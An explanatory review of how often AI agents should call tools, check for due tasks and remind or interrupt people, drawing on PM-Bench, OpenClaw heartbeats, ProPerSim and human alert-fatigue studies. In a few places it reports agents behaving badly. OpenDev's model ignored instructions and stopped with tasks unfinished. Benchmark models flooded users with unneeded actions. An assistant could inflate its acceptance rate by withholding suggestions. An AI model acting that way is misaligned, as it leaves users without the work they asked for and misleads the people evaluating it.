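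On questions that need facts from several sources, the 7B model averaged 2.1 calls, compared with 2.9 under ordinary GRPO, and its answers were more accurate. On maths, accuracy rose but the number of calls hardly changed. Part of the improvement may come from another change to the training, which gives more weight to words in correct answers that the model was unsure of.

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, identify a problem with easy questions. When every attempt at a question is correct, the accuracy signal disappears and only the economy signal is left, so training discourages correct attempts simply because they made more calls than average. Their method penalises calls only in correct attempts, and only on questions where more than a fifth of attempts succeed. It also keeps the economy signal smaller than the accuracy signal, apart from a small fixed allowance.

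On GSM8K, their 7B model went from 0.83 calls per problem to 0.02, while its accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 per cent. With tools switched off, it also beat the ordinary GRPO model by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME, which suggests that it had learned to solve more of each problem itself, not just to avoid the tool. But on AMC, another maths competition, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.3 per cent as calls fell from 1.44 to 1.02 per problem.

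*CARE-PO* uses a budget that doesn't change during training. A judge model takes a successful solution to each task, reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence those steps require. The number of steps becomes the budget, B. The cost of an attempt is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (\text{share of the evidence not found})$$

so a repeated call counts twice. The reward for a correct answer is 1 when u is 1, more when u is lower and less when it is higher, always staying between 0.5 and 1.5.

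Suppose the budget for the medium question is four searches. A correct attempt that finds all the evidence in four searches has a cost of 4/4 + 0 = 1, the same as a correct guess made without searching (0/4 + 1 = 1). Searching therefore earns 0.80 on average and guessing 0.45. A failed attempt gets partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than any correct answer would earn. The method also adds the known successful solution to each group of attempts, so that even when every attempt fails without making a call, there is a successful one to compare them with.

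None of the three models trained this way collapsed. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, the 27B model in its low-effort mode halved its calls and raised its success rate from 51.3 to 57.4 per cent. The 9B model made 59 per cent fewer calls in that mode with almost the same success rate. Over half of that reduction came from runs that would previously have used all 20 permitted calls, and nearly all of those runs had failed.

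But 21 per cent of the calls the 9B model dropped were necessary, according to the judge that labelled the calls. This loss barely affected the success rate on GAIA, perhaps because its tasks involve many unnecessary calls that can be removed. The model's accuracy fell on all four sets of shorter questions, most of which need only two facts, and on one set it dropped from 75.8 to 63.2 per cent.

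## How often an agent should check: PM-Bench and heartbeats

Some requests concern the future, such as "book the appointment when a slot opens". The agent must decide whether and when to check, and the conversation contains no cue that the time has come.

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later, at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests language models on it with a simulated week, adapted from a board game that psychologists use to study how this kind of memory changes with age.

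### A simulated week

The week has 80 steps, between 10 and 13 a day. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue, such as pouring coffee. That choice only keeps the agent occupied. The agent also gets a menu of other actions and selects any that are due. The menu mixes real tasks with decoys, and its numbering changes every day, so the agent can't memorise that task 22 is the antibiotic.

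The benchmark scores 81 tasks. Some become due when a cue appears in the scene, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast. Others are due at a set time, such as sending a library email at 11:50. Another 15 become due when something changes in one of 11 hidden channels, which include email, the calendar, a bank balance and a clinic's appointment portal. The clock is also a hidden channel. The agent sees a channel only when it queries it, and it can make unlimited queries before acting.

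Instructions can also change during the week. The agent receives two cancellations, six new times and three other revisions, and it has to carry seven tasks over to a later day. A program checked that an agent monitoring the right channels could complete every task on time, so a miss can't be blamed on an impossible task.

### How Set-F1 scores the agent

At each step, the scoring program compares the actions the agent selected with those that were due. It adds up the hits (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN) over the week and combines them in an F1 score, the measure that RedundancyBench also uses:

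$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose ten tasks are due. An agent that does eight of them, misses two and does two things that weren't due scores 16/(16 + 2 + 2) = 0.8. An agent that does everything on the menu completes all ten but also does 20 things that weren't due, so it scores 20/(20 + 20 + 0) = 0.5. An agent that does nothing scores 0, though it would get full marks for efficiency under *ToolTurns*.

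Set-F1 also determines how sure an agent should be before it acts. Its denominator is the number of due tasks plus the number of actions selected, so one more action raises the expected score if its chance of being due is greater than about half the agent's current score. Weaker agents therefore have more reason to guess. The careful agent should take any action with more than a 40 per cent chance of being due, while an agent scoring 0.5 should take any above 25 per cent.

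Set-F1 also does not account for how much harm each error would do. It penalises an unneeded dose of antibiotics and an unneeded wash of a mug equally.

The program counts monitoring queries separately, and they don't affect the score. An agent could read all 11 channels at all 80 steps, making 880 queries, without losing marks. This avoids penalising necessary checks, but developers can't use Set-F1 alone to detect when an agent checks too often. They have to compare the score with the query count and decide how much weight to give each query.

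### More nudges, more false alarms

Liu and Gabriel tried several ways of helping the agent. One was a written list of up to five pending tasks, which the agent had to update at every step. Another was a heartbeat, a timer that prompts the agent at fixed intervals. Here, each prompt lists channels worth checking but doesn't reveal any cues, and its timing is unrelated to when tasks are due. In one version, the agent could switch the heartbeat on or off and choose between 30-minute and 60-minute intervals. In two others, the software switched it on every morning.

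Eight models went through the same week once with each set-up. In the table, Set-F1 is the average of the eight models' scores, and the other columns are totals. The numbers of hits and hidden cues caught are calculated from the percentages that Liu and Gabriel publish.

| Set-up | Set-F1 | Hits (of 648) | False alarms | Queries | Hidden cues caught (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 358 | 199 | 106 | 4 |
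| Written task list | 62.8% | 358 | 134 | 118 | 2 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 398 | 178 | 130 | 12 |
| Forced heartbeat, 60 minutes | 56.6% | 378 | 422 | 172 | 13 |
| Forced heartbeat, 30 minutes | 57.8% | 394 | 489 | 203 | 19 |
| Coordinator with three helpers | 45.2% | 274 | 273 | 1,661 | 6 |

In the paper's tables, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent with the optional heartbeat, the highest score of any model in any set-up. The abstract gives a GPT-5.4 agent's score as 65.1 per cent, but that is the average for all eight models with the optional heartbeat.

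The optional heartbeat's lead depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.0 per cent without help and 71.9 with the optional heartbeat. The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored only 50.0 and 48.5 with it. If Qwen3-8B is excluded, the written list scores slightly higher than the optional heartbeat, at 65.0 per cent against 64.1. Each model was run only once per set-up, so it is hard to know whether Qwen3-8B's improvement would happen again.

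The written list didn't add any hits. Its whole advantage over no help came from 65 fewer false alarms, perhaps because the models had to write down when each task was due.

The forced 30-minute heartbeat helped the models notice things they had to look for. Compared with the optional version, they caught seven more hidden cues and completed 11 more of the tasks that required checking the clock. But they missed about 22 more tasks whose cue was in the scene in front of them, so total hits fell slightly, and they raised 311 more false alarms. Even with the forced heartbeat, they caught only 19 hidden cues, or 15.8 per cent of those available.

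The nudges were meant to make the models check, but they mostly made them act. Compared with no help, the forced 30-minute heartbeat added 97 queries and 290 false alarms. Some models reacted much worse than others. The average share of actions that were due was 63 per cent across models, but 45 per cent when all their actions were pooled, so the models that acted most were generally less accurate. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it includes the line "If you are unsure, you may still act".

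The models also ignored many of the nudges. Steps are more than an hour apart on average, so a 30-minute heartbeat was probably due before nearly every step, but the models made fewer than one query for every three steps.

Checking far more often didn't solve the problem either. In the last set-up in the table, three helpers suggested channels to check, the software ran every suggestion, and a coordinating model decided what to do. This set-up averaged 2.6 queries per step and caught six hidden cues. When Liu and Gabriel replayed the same runs and took every action that a majority of the helpers had proposed, the number of cues caught rose to 20, so the queries had found cues that the coordinator didn't act on. But the replay also produced 655 false alarms and scored 37.2 per cent.

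### OpenClaw's half-hourly check

Developers of working assistants have to choose a checking interval without knowing when tasks will fall due. OpenClaw is an assistant that people can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation describes a version in which a heartbeat wakes the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some users who connect it to an Anthropic account. The prompt tells the model to follow a short checklist if there is one, and includes the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, which the software discards so the user never sees it.

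A 30-minute interval means 48 checks a day. According to an older version of the page, each check uses about 100,000 tokens if the model rereads the whole conversation, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts afresh, as OpenClaw recommends for saving money. That is about 4.8 million tokens a day with rereading, or at most 240,000 without it. But a model that starts afresh can't see earlier messages, such as one from an hour ago in which the user said they had already rung the clinic.

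The interval also limits what the agent can catch. If an earlier dental slot appears at a random moment and another patient takes it 20 minutes later, an agent that checks every 30 minutes will find it two times in three. Checking every 20 minutes would always find it, but would require 50% more checks.

Users can restrict heartbeats to active hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., and OpenClaw then skips the checks outside those hours. This saves money and prevents messages at night. But if the clinic emails at 11 p.m. to move an appointment to 8:30 the next morning, the assistant won't read the email until after the appointment time. OpenClaw also skips the check if the checklist file exists but is empty. If the file is missing, OpenClaw runs the check and the model decides what to do.

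The silent reply can cause misses too. When a reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, this version removes that phrase and discards the remaining text if it is 300 characters or fewer. This is useful for filler such as "all quiet this morning". But if the model wrongly adds HEARTBEAT_OK to "Your dentist has moved Thursday's appointment to noon", the user never gets the message. The documentation tells the model not to include the phrase in an alert, so preventing this error depends on the model following that instruction.

 

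A rule that makes silence easy may also encourage the model to do too little, and OpenClaw's default instructions are meant to counter this. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), they include the line "don't just reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time" and direct the model to use heartbeats productively. But the heartbeat prompt calls for that reply whenever nothing needs attention. If nothing needs attention all day, it calls for the reply at all 48 checks, and the model can obey the instruction to vary its replies only by finding something else to do at least once.

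### Checking often and messaging often

How often an agent checks and how often it messages someone are separate settings. An assistant could check a clinic's page every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, and send one message when a slot opens. Another could check once each morning and send ten messages about what it found.

OpenClaw's defaults show that an agent can send more messages without checking more often. In the version described above, the model checked every 30 minutes but sent nothing to a chat app unless the user chose a destination. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer version, which turns the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". This job still runs every 30 minutes by default, but it sends its results to the owner as direct messages.

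The newer version also drops a filter that held back duplicate heartbeat messages, so users may get repeated updates, according to the documentation. An assistant that finds an unpaid bill at 9:00 may report it again at 9:30 if the bill is still unpaid. The suggested prompt therefore tells the model to report only changes that need attention and otherwise to reply NO_REPLY, which keeps the assistant silent.

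A more reliable way to avoid repeats is to have a short program do the checking. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes scripts that compare a source with its last saved state and call the model only if something has changed. These scripts can run every 30 seconds. The same page gives friendly check-ins with the user their own schedule, so the scripts can run more often without adding check-ins.

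*HiMe* (2026) compares the two approaches for a health assistant that monitors data from wearable devices. In one, a model analysed the data on a fixed schedule. In the other, the model first wrote a simple statistical condition, and the software ran the model again only when the data met that condition. The second approach used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens. With Qwen3-8B, it also found more of the anomalies that the researchers had planted (89 per cent against 69), but with the two largest models it found fewer (43 per cent against 57, and 52 against 58). A model that reads all the data may notice anomalies that a condition written in advance does not cover.

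A script can also be silent because it has broken. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a watcher that goes quiet when its check fails "looks healthy while broken", so failures need their own messages. Under the default rules in OpenClaw's *Automation delivery*, a failure alert normally goes out after two failed runs in a row. Further failures with the same cause send no more alerts until a run has succeeded, and an alert about a new cause has to wait until an hour after the last alert. After ten failures in a row, OpenClaw switches off a recurring job and sends a notice.

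Quiet hours can apply to either setting. OpenClaw skips the check outside its active hours. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes an open-source agent called Leon that postpones notifications during quiet hours. Leon also waits longer before its next suggestion if the user turns one down. Unlike a fixed interval, this delay uses evidence about what the user wants, but a user who declines one suggestion may still want a reminder about something else.

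Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes similar limits for its Hermes agent. The shortest interval is 60 seconds, and if the agent is busy through several heartbeats, it gets only one afterwards. The prompt tells it to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. On messaging apps, it can also stay silent. But in the documentation's example, the user asks for a summary when software tests finish, and the agent writes after 15 minutes that they are still running and there is "Nothing to report yet".

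Agents can also choose their own interval, as they could with PM-Bench's optional heartbeat. OpenClaw lets a job propose the time of its next check, within limits that the user sets. The ProactiveAgent library, which *Proactive AI* (2026) describes, has the agent choose how long to sleep and then, when it wakes, decide whether to say anything. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for a coding agent's wake-up tool, which tell the agent to think about what it is waiting for. If a test run takes about eight minutes, an agent that wakes every minute processes the conversation eight times to learn what one well-timed check would show.

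### Limiting nudges to the agent

Reminders sent to the agent don't interrupt a person, but too many can still do harm. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a terminal-based coding agent that Bui developed. Bui found that in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls, the model began to neglect its original instructions. It would stop with tasks unfinished, or give up after an error when it had been told to retry.

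OpenDev's software checks for eight situations, such as a failed call that the agent hasn't retried, or an attempt to finish while the to-do list still has open items. When it detects one, it adds a short reminder just before the model's next decision. Unlike PM-Bench heartbeats, which go off whether or not anything is due, these reminders depend on what the agent has just done. They can also discourage excessive checking, since one of the eight situations is five or more reads in a row.

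Each reminder has a limit. The agent gets at most two reminders about unfinished to-do items and three about recovering from an error. Some others, such as a prompt to start an approved plan, appear only once. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. Bui also argues that a constant reminder becomes noise that the model ignores. These lessons come from building the tool rather than from a controlled experiment, so they don't show that two reminders work better than one or four.

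After the last permitted reminder, OpenDev accepts the agent's decision. This keeps the reminders from repeating forever when an item on the list is impossible, but if the agent is wrong, the item stays undone and the user has to notice.

The way a nudge reaches the agent can also waste model calls. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system in which agents work on open-ended research problems and submit solutions for scoring. By default, the system prompts an agent to reflect after every submission and to change direction after five submissions without improvement. An agent that finds this too frequent can choose to reflect after every third submission instead. To deliver a prompt, the software interrupts the agent and restarts it, often after the agent has sent its next request to the model. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that this wasted about 10 per cent of model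 calls. Its own software puts the advice in the result the agent receives after submitting a solution, so the agent gets the same kind of nudge without losing a call.

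## What repeated reminders do to people

Too many reminders waste an agent's model calls and can change how a person responds to the next one. Someone who gets three about the same dentist appointment may stop reading them or turn off all reminders. A penalty for unnecessary reminders should reflect the size of this harm. Two of the most detailed attempts to measure it come from a network of clinics and a charity, neither of which used an AI assistant.

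### Alert fatigue in clinics

Medical record software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them about care that is due, such as a flu vaccination. Clinicians override most of these alerts, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that people respond less when they get too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes of this fatigue. The first is that clinicians have too much to sort through and can't pick out the useful alerts. The second is that they become desensitised, so an alert loses its effect as they get used to it. Fixing overload would require fewer alerts, but redesigning them might be enough to fix desensitisation.

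The team analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent of reminders. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20 per cent of reminders would accept about 14 per cent with one more per visit. The rate was also 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to be the cause.

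Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six new reminders lost its effect after an early peak. It was for flu vaccination, which more patients will already have had elsewhere as the season goes on. Six reminders is a small sample, though. They also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

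The study compared clinicians with each other and didn't change how many reminders anyone got, so the extra reminders may not have caused the 30 per cent drop. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less relevant. Simple overload also doesn't explain why clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more of their reminders. If the extra reminders did cause the drop, a clinic could get more reminders accepted by sending fewer. Going from two reminders per visit to three would raise the number accepted by 5 per cent (3/2 × 0.7 = 1.05), but going from three to four would lower it by 7 per cent (4/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.93). The median was 3.2 reminders per visit.

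Timing may also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said they dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for something else. The reminders in the New York study also usually appeared when a chart was opened. The same participant wanted a new alert, a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

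### A second email to donors

In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) varied how many messages people got. The Danish charity DanChurchAid emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money. A week later, a randomly chosen half got a reminder if they had neither given nor unsubscribed.

The reminder raised the share of people who gave from 0.35 per cent (30 people) to 0.53 per cent (46). It also raised the share who unsubscribed from 2.1 per cent (186 people) to 3.7 per cent (318). The charity lost about eight subscribers for each extra donor. The increase in donors could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but the increase in unsubscriptions almost certainly isn't.

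In a second experiment, about 43,500 people got the same email with different closing notes. One group read that the charity normally writes once a month, and 0.49 per cent of them unsubscribed. Another group read that it would send only one email in the next three months, and 0.30 per cent unsubscribed. The two groups were about equally likely to give. Some people evidently unsubscribed because of the emails they expected, not just the one they had received.

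Damgaard and Gravert used this behaviour to estimate an annoyance cost, the amount a person would pay not to get an email. In their model, every email has the same annoyance cost, and people give when they happen to feel generous enough. They unsubscribe when the annoyance they expect from future emails outweighs the value of being reminded to give. Damgaard and Gravert first used 54 months of donation records to estimate how people's generosity varies. They then found that the model matched the actual unsubscription rate at an annoyance cost of 12.95 kroner ($2.35), about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage.

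The model values an email at 723 kroner to someone who gives, mostly for the satisfaction of giving. Since only 1.53 per cent of people give in a typical month, the average effect on a recipient is a small loss:

$$0.0153 \times 723 - 0.9847 \times 12.95 \approx -1.69 \text{ kroner}$$

The charity still gains about 1 krone per person after allowing for lost future donations. A sender that counts only its own gains would therefore keep sending emails that leave the average recipient worse off.

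The figure of 12.95 kroner is only as reliable as the model, which estimates it from the half a per cent of people who left but applies it to everyone, including those who delete such emails without a thought. The published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018), concludes that ignoring hidden costs overstates the benefit to donors by a factor of ten. Taken literally, that means donors gained slightly, whereas in the earlier version they lost.

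### More suggestions from a programming assistant

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react when an AI assistant offers help more often. In the study, 65 students worked on Python tasks in an online code editor. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, assigned at random. All the assistants used GPT-4o.

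The standard version offered suggestions when the student paused, if at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or interaction. A second version could also preview each change in the student's code. The frequent version cut the wait to 5 seconds. The gains below are relative to the ordinary assistant.

| Version | Minimum wait | Suggestions at a time | Gain in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
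|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Standard with preview | 20 seconds | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Frequent | 5 seconds | 5 | 12% | 47% |

All three versions helped students pass more tests, so an evaluator who scored only success would have approved the frequent version. But fewer than half of that version's users preferred it to ordinary chat, and some called it distracting or annoying. Its users opened more suggestions per task than users of the standard version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences could be due to chance.

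The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. The frequent version also showed more suggestions at once and lacked the prompts that guided the standard version, so its suggestions may have been worse. The ordinary assistant didn't have access to the student's code, which may explain part of the gain in all three versions.

GPT-4o is an old model, and people might put up with more interruptions from a better one. But later studies of developers' everyday work suggest that timing still matters. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers accepted 4.9 per cent of suggestions shown without delay, 15.4 per cent with fixed delays and 18.6 per cent with delays that adapted to the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tend to follow longer gaps.

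An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by withholding anything doubtful, including suggestions developers would have accepted, so the number accepted is a useful check. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), a filter reduced the suggestions shown from 2,319 to 1,422, while the number accepted rose from 427 to 486. If the periods before and after the filter was introduced were otherwise similar, it removed mostly unwanted suggestions. Neither this study nor the one on delays assigned developers to conditions at random, so other changes could have contributed to the results.

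Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed professional developers using an AI assistant for five working days. Developers took up 52 per cent of the assistant's offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished set of changes). They dismissed 62 per cent of the offers of more help it made just after they had rejected one of its edits, and one developer said this felt "like advertisement". These rates stayed steady, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8. The people who found the assistant most annoying may have been the first to stop using it.

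### How the cost adds up

None of these studies shows that each reminder is more of a burden than the one before. In their models, Damgaard and Gravert assume that every email is an equal burden, and Ancker and colleagues assume that each extra reminder lowers acceptance by the same percentage. In the first donation experiment, about 2.1 per cent of people unsubscribed after one email, and the second email added about 1.5 percentage points. This could mean that the second email was no more annoying, or that the most easily annoyed people had already left. A designer who wants to penalise each reminder more than the last will need other evidence.

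There is better evidence that repeats do more harm than new messages. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was lower when a higher share of reminders were repeats, even after accounting for the total number of reminders. The strongest test comes from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose ignored suggestions could reappear in a different visual form. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a randomised test in which developers dismissed 22 per cent fewer suggestions when these reappearances were blocked. They also accepted 1.5 per cent fewer, which could be due to chance, although the margin of error allows for a drop of up to 7 per cent.

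A complete ban on repeats would still make people miss some useful reminders. After overriding a reminder the first time, clinicians in the New York study accepted about 12 per cent of its repeats, compared with 0.1 per cent for drug alerts. Some of the repeated reminders may have been for a newly due test, since certain diabetes tests are due every three months. Someone who ignores a dentist reminder may never have seen it, whereas a programmer who ignores a suggestion probably had it on screen.

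A middle course is to stop once the reminders have clearly failed. Gravert gives an example in Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*. If someone hasn't practised for five days, the language app Duolingo notifies them that its reminders don't seem to be working and pauses the reminders for a while.

Repeated reminders can also make people miss later, useful ones. This is clearest for the donors, because those who unsubscribe get no more emails, even in months when they would have been glad to give. Damgaard and Gravert estimate that the charity lost 0.62 kroner a month per unsubscriber, but the standard error is about 2 kroner, so the size of the loss is uncertain. People who stay subscribed may also become less attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content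 by 41 per cent.

This harm changes when an assistant should send a reminder. The earlier threshold of 10 per cent assumed that a missed appointment is nine times as bad as a needless reminder. If each needless reminder also has a 2 per cent chance of making the person turn off all reminders, and they would then miss five appointments, its harm rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, from 0.11 to 0.21 of a missed appointment. The threshold then rises from 10 to about 17 per cent. The five appointments are invented, but 2 per cent is close to the share of donors who unsubscribed after the first email.

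Evaluators can't detect this loss by testing one task at a time, because the missed appointments come later. They would have to follow the same person through several reminders and check whether that person acts on a later one that matters.

### From clinicians and donors to personal assistants

The numbers from clinics and charities probably don't apply to personal assistants. The median clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, and overriding an alert is often the right decision. The donors were being asked for money, and the most common reason they gave for unsubscribing was that they no longer wanted to give to the charity. Someone who asks an assistant to make sure they don't forget a dentist appointment wants to go, so a reminder should be more useful to them and cause less guilt.

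When someone mutes a personal assistant, they lose more than a donor who unsubscribes from one charity's emails, because muting blocks unrelated reminders too. Someone who mutes an assistant because it keeps mentioning an unpaid bill will also miss the reminder about the dentist.

The importance of timing seems more likely to carry over. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of support for care and wellbeing, in which 18 users accepted the same suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. People who welcome a suggestion may be more likely to call the moment appropriate, so the true effect of timing could be smaller.

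Preferences also vary, and few people have had much chance to form them. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that offers help in daily life, 18 of the 20 participants had never used a proactive personal assistant. The randomised tests of programming assistants lasted between 40 minutes and two weeks, so they don't show whether people would still read an assistant's reminders after six months.

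## ProPerSim: frequency as a criterion of its own

Testing whether people still read an assistant's reminders after months of use takes months, so some researchers simulate the person instead. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which a language model plays the resident and rates an assistant's unrequested suggestions. Its rubric scores frequency separately, and an assistant can lose points for making suggestions too rarely as well as too often.

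The resident spends the day on activities such as washing, cooking and working at a desk, each lasting 10 to 30 minutes. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant sees what the resident is doing and either makes a suggestion or replies "No Recommendation". The resident rates both kinds of response. Earlier tests of this kind consulted the assistant only when the user did something. This assistant has 24 chances an hour to speak, so it should stay silent most of the time.

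### Four yes-or-no criteria

OpenAI's o1 model generated a long list of criteria, which Kim and colleagues cut to ten. They then surveyed 353 people aged 21 to 68 and dropped the two criteria that fewer than half considered necessary: diversity (suggestions should vary) and interruption (suggestions shouldn't needlessly break the person's concentration). Dropping interruption is surprising in a rubric for unrequested suggestions, but respondents may have felt that timing and frequency already covered it.

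The team merged the other eight into four criteria:

- Personal preference: the content suits the resident's interests and way of life.
- Frequency: suggestions come neither too often nor too seldom.
- Timing: the suggestion suits the moment.
- Communication and safety: the tone is right, and the suggestion respects the resident's privacy and safety.

Each criterion is worth one point. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answers yes or no to each because a pilot with scores between 0 and 1 produced inconsistent ratings. The survey's frequency criterion only ruled out too many suggestions, and the final version also rules out too few.

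### How the judge recognises too many suggestions

The template for frequency is "I prefer receiving recommendations" and a blank for a rate, such as "twice every 3 hours". GPT-4o filled in the blank for each of 32 invented residents, who differ in personality, age, job and habits. The instructions required numbers instead of vague words such as "few". A retired teacher wants two or three suggestions a day, and a travelling artist wants about two every three hours. The people in the survey only helped to choose the criteria, so these rates are GPT-4o's guesses about what such residents would want.

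The judge also receives a memory of the day, so that it can take into account how often the assistant has already spoken. This memory contains the last 10 minutes in full and summaries of earlier one-hour or four-hour periods, each with a count of suggestions. In one published example, the resident, an interior designer, wanted about two suggestions every two to three hours, but the memory shows 85 between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. and another 22 in the following hour.

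The judge checks frequency twice, once for too many suggestions and once for too few, and the assistant gets the point only if it passes both checks. The judge must fail the assistant on the first check if a suggestion pushes the rate above the preferred one, however useful the suggestion is, and on the second if staying silent leaves the rate too low.

In the paper's main example, the assistant recommends a book while the resident is enjoying a strong espresso. The recommendation earns three points because the book suits the resident's taste, the moment is convenient and the tone is right. It loses the frequency point because the assistant has already made more suggestions than the resident wants, so it scores 3 out of 4. The same recommendation would have scored 4 if the assistant had made fewer suggestions beforehand. A judge therefore needs to know about the earlier suggestions to score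 frequency.

The wording of the checks is flawed. The second check includes a general instruction to give 0 if the frequency is lower than preferred. Taken literally, this penalises a suggestion that ends a long silence. The first check could similarly penalise an assistant for going quiet after talking too much. Both checks also include an instruction to consider whether silence is appropriate, so a sensible judge would probably avoid these mistakes.

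### From 24 suggestions an hour to six

ProPerSim trained a separate copy of the assistant, based on Llama 3.3 70B, for each resident. At each step, the assistant drafted two responses, either of which could be silence, and the resident scored both. At the end of each simulated day, direct preference optimisation made the higher-scoring responses more likely. The average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 out of 4 over two weeks. A version that saw its past scores in its prompt but had no training still scored only about 2.5 on the last day.

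The assistant began by making 24 suggestions an hour, one at every opportunity. After training, it made about six. Kim and colleagues report clear gains in its scores for frequency, timing and communication. Its average score for personal preference hardly changed. The average for suggestions rose from 0.77 to 0.83 on this criterion, but silences, which averaged only about 0.61, became much more common.

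Six suggestions an hour is still a lot, at 96 in a 16-hour day. In all six published preference profiles, the resident wants no more than one an hour, and in four of those the limit is five a day or fewer. Unless the other 26 residents want far more, the trained assistant was still making suggestions several times as often as residents wanted.

The average score can hide this because it includes every silence. If all six suggestions in an hour lost the frequency point and all eighteen silences kept it, the frequency score would still be 0.75. The team also measured the share of suggestions that were successful, but they counted any suggestion that scored at least 3 as a success, so the book recommendation qualifies even though it came too soon after others. This success rate rose from 51 to 72 per cent, while successful suggestions fell from about twelve an hour to about four, and unsuccessful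 ones from about twelve to about two.

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) criticises averages like these in a study of an assistant that guides people through physical tasks. One premature instruction among hundreds of video frames barely changes the accuracy score but can lead the person into a mistake. The paper instead measures how much time the assistant could save and strictly penalises false alarms.

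Kim and colleagues didn't test an assistant that never speaks, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If it always lost the frequency point, always got the points for timing and communication, and averaged 0.61 for preference, it would score about 2.6, between the untrained assistant's 2.2 and the trained one's 3.3. But one resident wants only two suggestions a day, so silence is right at 382 of the 384 steps in a 16-hour day. If the judge gave the frequency point at nearly all of those steps, the silent assistant would average about 3.6 with that resident. The rubric therefore discourages doing too little only for residents who want fairly frequent suggestions.

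Three graduate students checked the ratings by observing each resident for half an hour in the morning, afternoon and evening, and reading the scores and the reasons for them. They judged 90.54 per cent of the ratings reasonable, which suggests that the ratings usually fit the written profiles. But the students weren't receiving 96 suggestions a day themselves, and the test was fairly easy to pass because they reviewed scores that came with explanations instead of first giving their own.

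### A threshold for speaking up

A frequency criterion is a rough version of the earlier threshold for sending a reminder. With C_FA as the cost of a false alarm and C_miss as the cost of a miss, the assistant should speak when p, the chance that the person wants help, is high enough:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Earlier reminders can change the penalty for a needless one. If a needless reminder has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of 4, a reminder is worth sending when the chance that it is wanted is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the person has already had several reminders and the penalty for another needless one is 4, this threshold rises to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. A reminder with a 30 per cent chance of being wanted is then worth sending as the first of the day, but not after the others.

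ProPerSim's criterion replaces this gradual rise with a single step. A suggestion loses no points for frequency while the assistant stays within the preferred rate, and one point once the assistant exceeds it. The step is the same size however harmful a miss would be. For example, suppose the assistant has already made too many suggestions when it notices that the resident may have left the gas on. If a miss does 36 units of harm and a false alarm does 4, the threshold is only 0.1, so the assistant should speak even if it is probably wrong. Under the rubric, the warning loses the same point as the book recommendation.

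It is unclear how quickly the penalty for a false alarm should rise with repeated reminders. The studies of clinicians and donors don't show that each reminder is more burdensome than the last, although repeats seem to do more harm than new messages. Earlier reminders can also lower p, since someone who has read two reminders about a dentist appointment is less likely to need a third.

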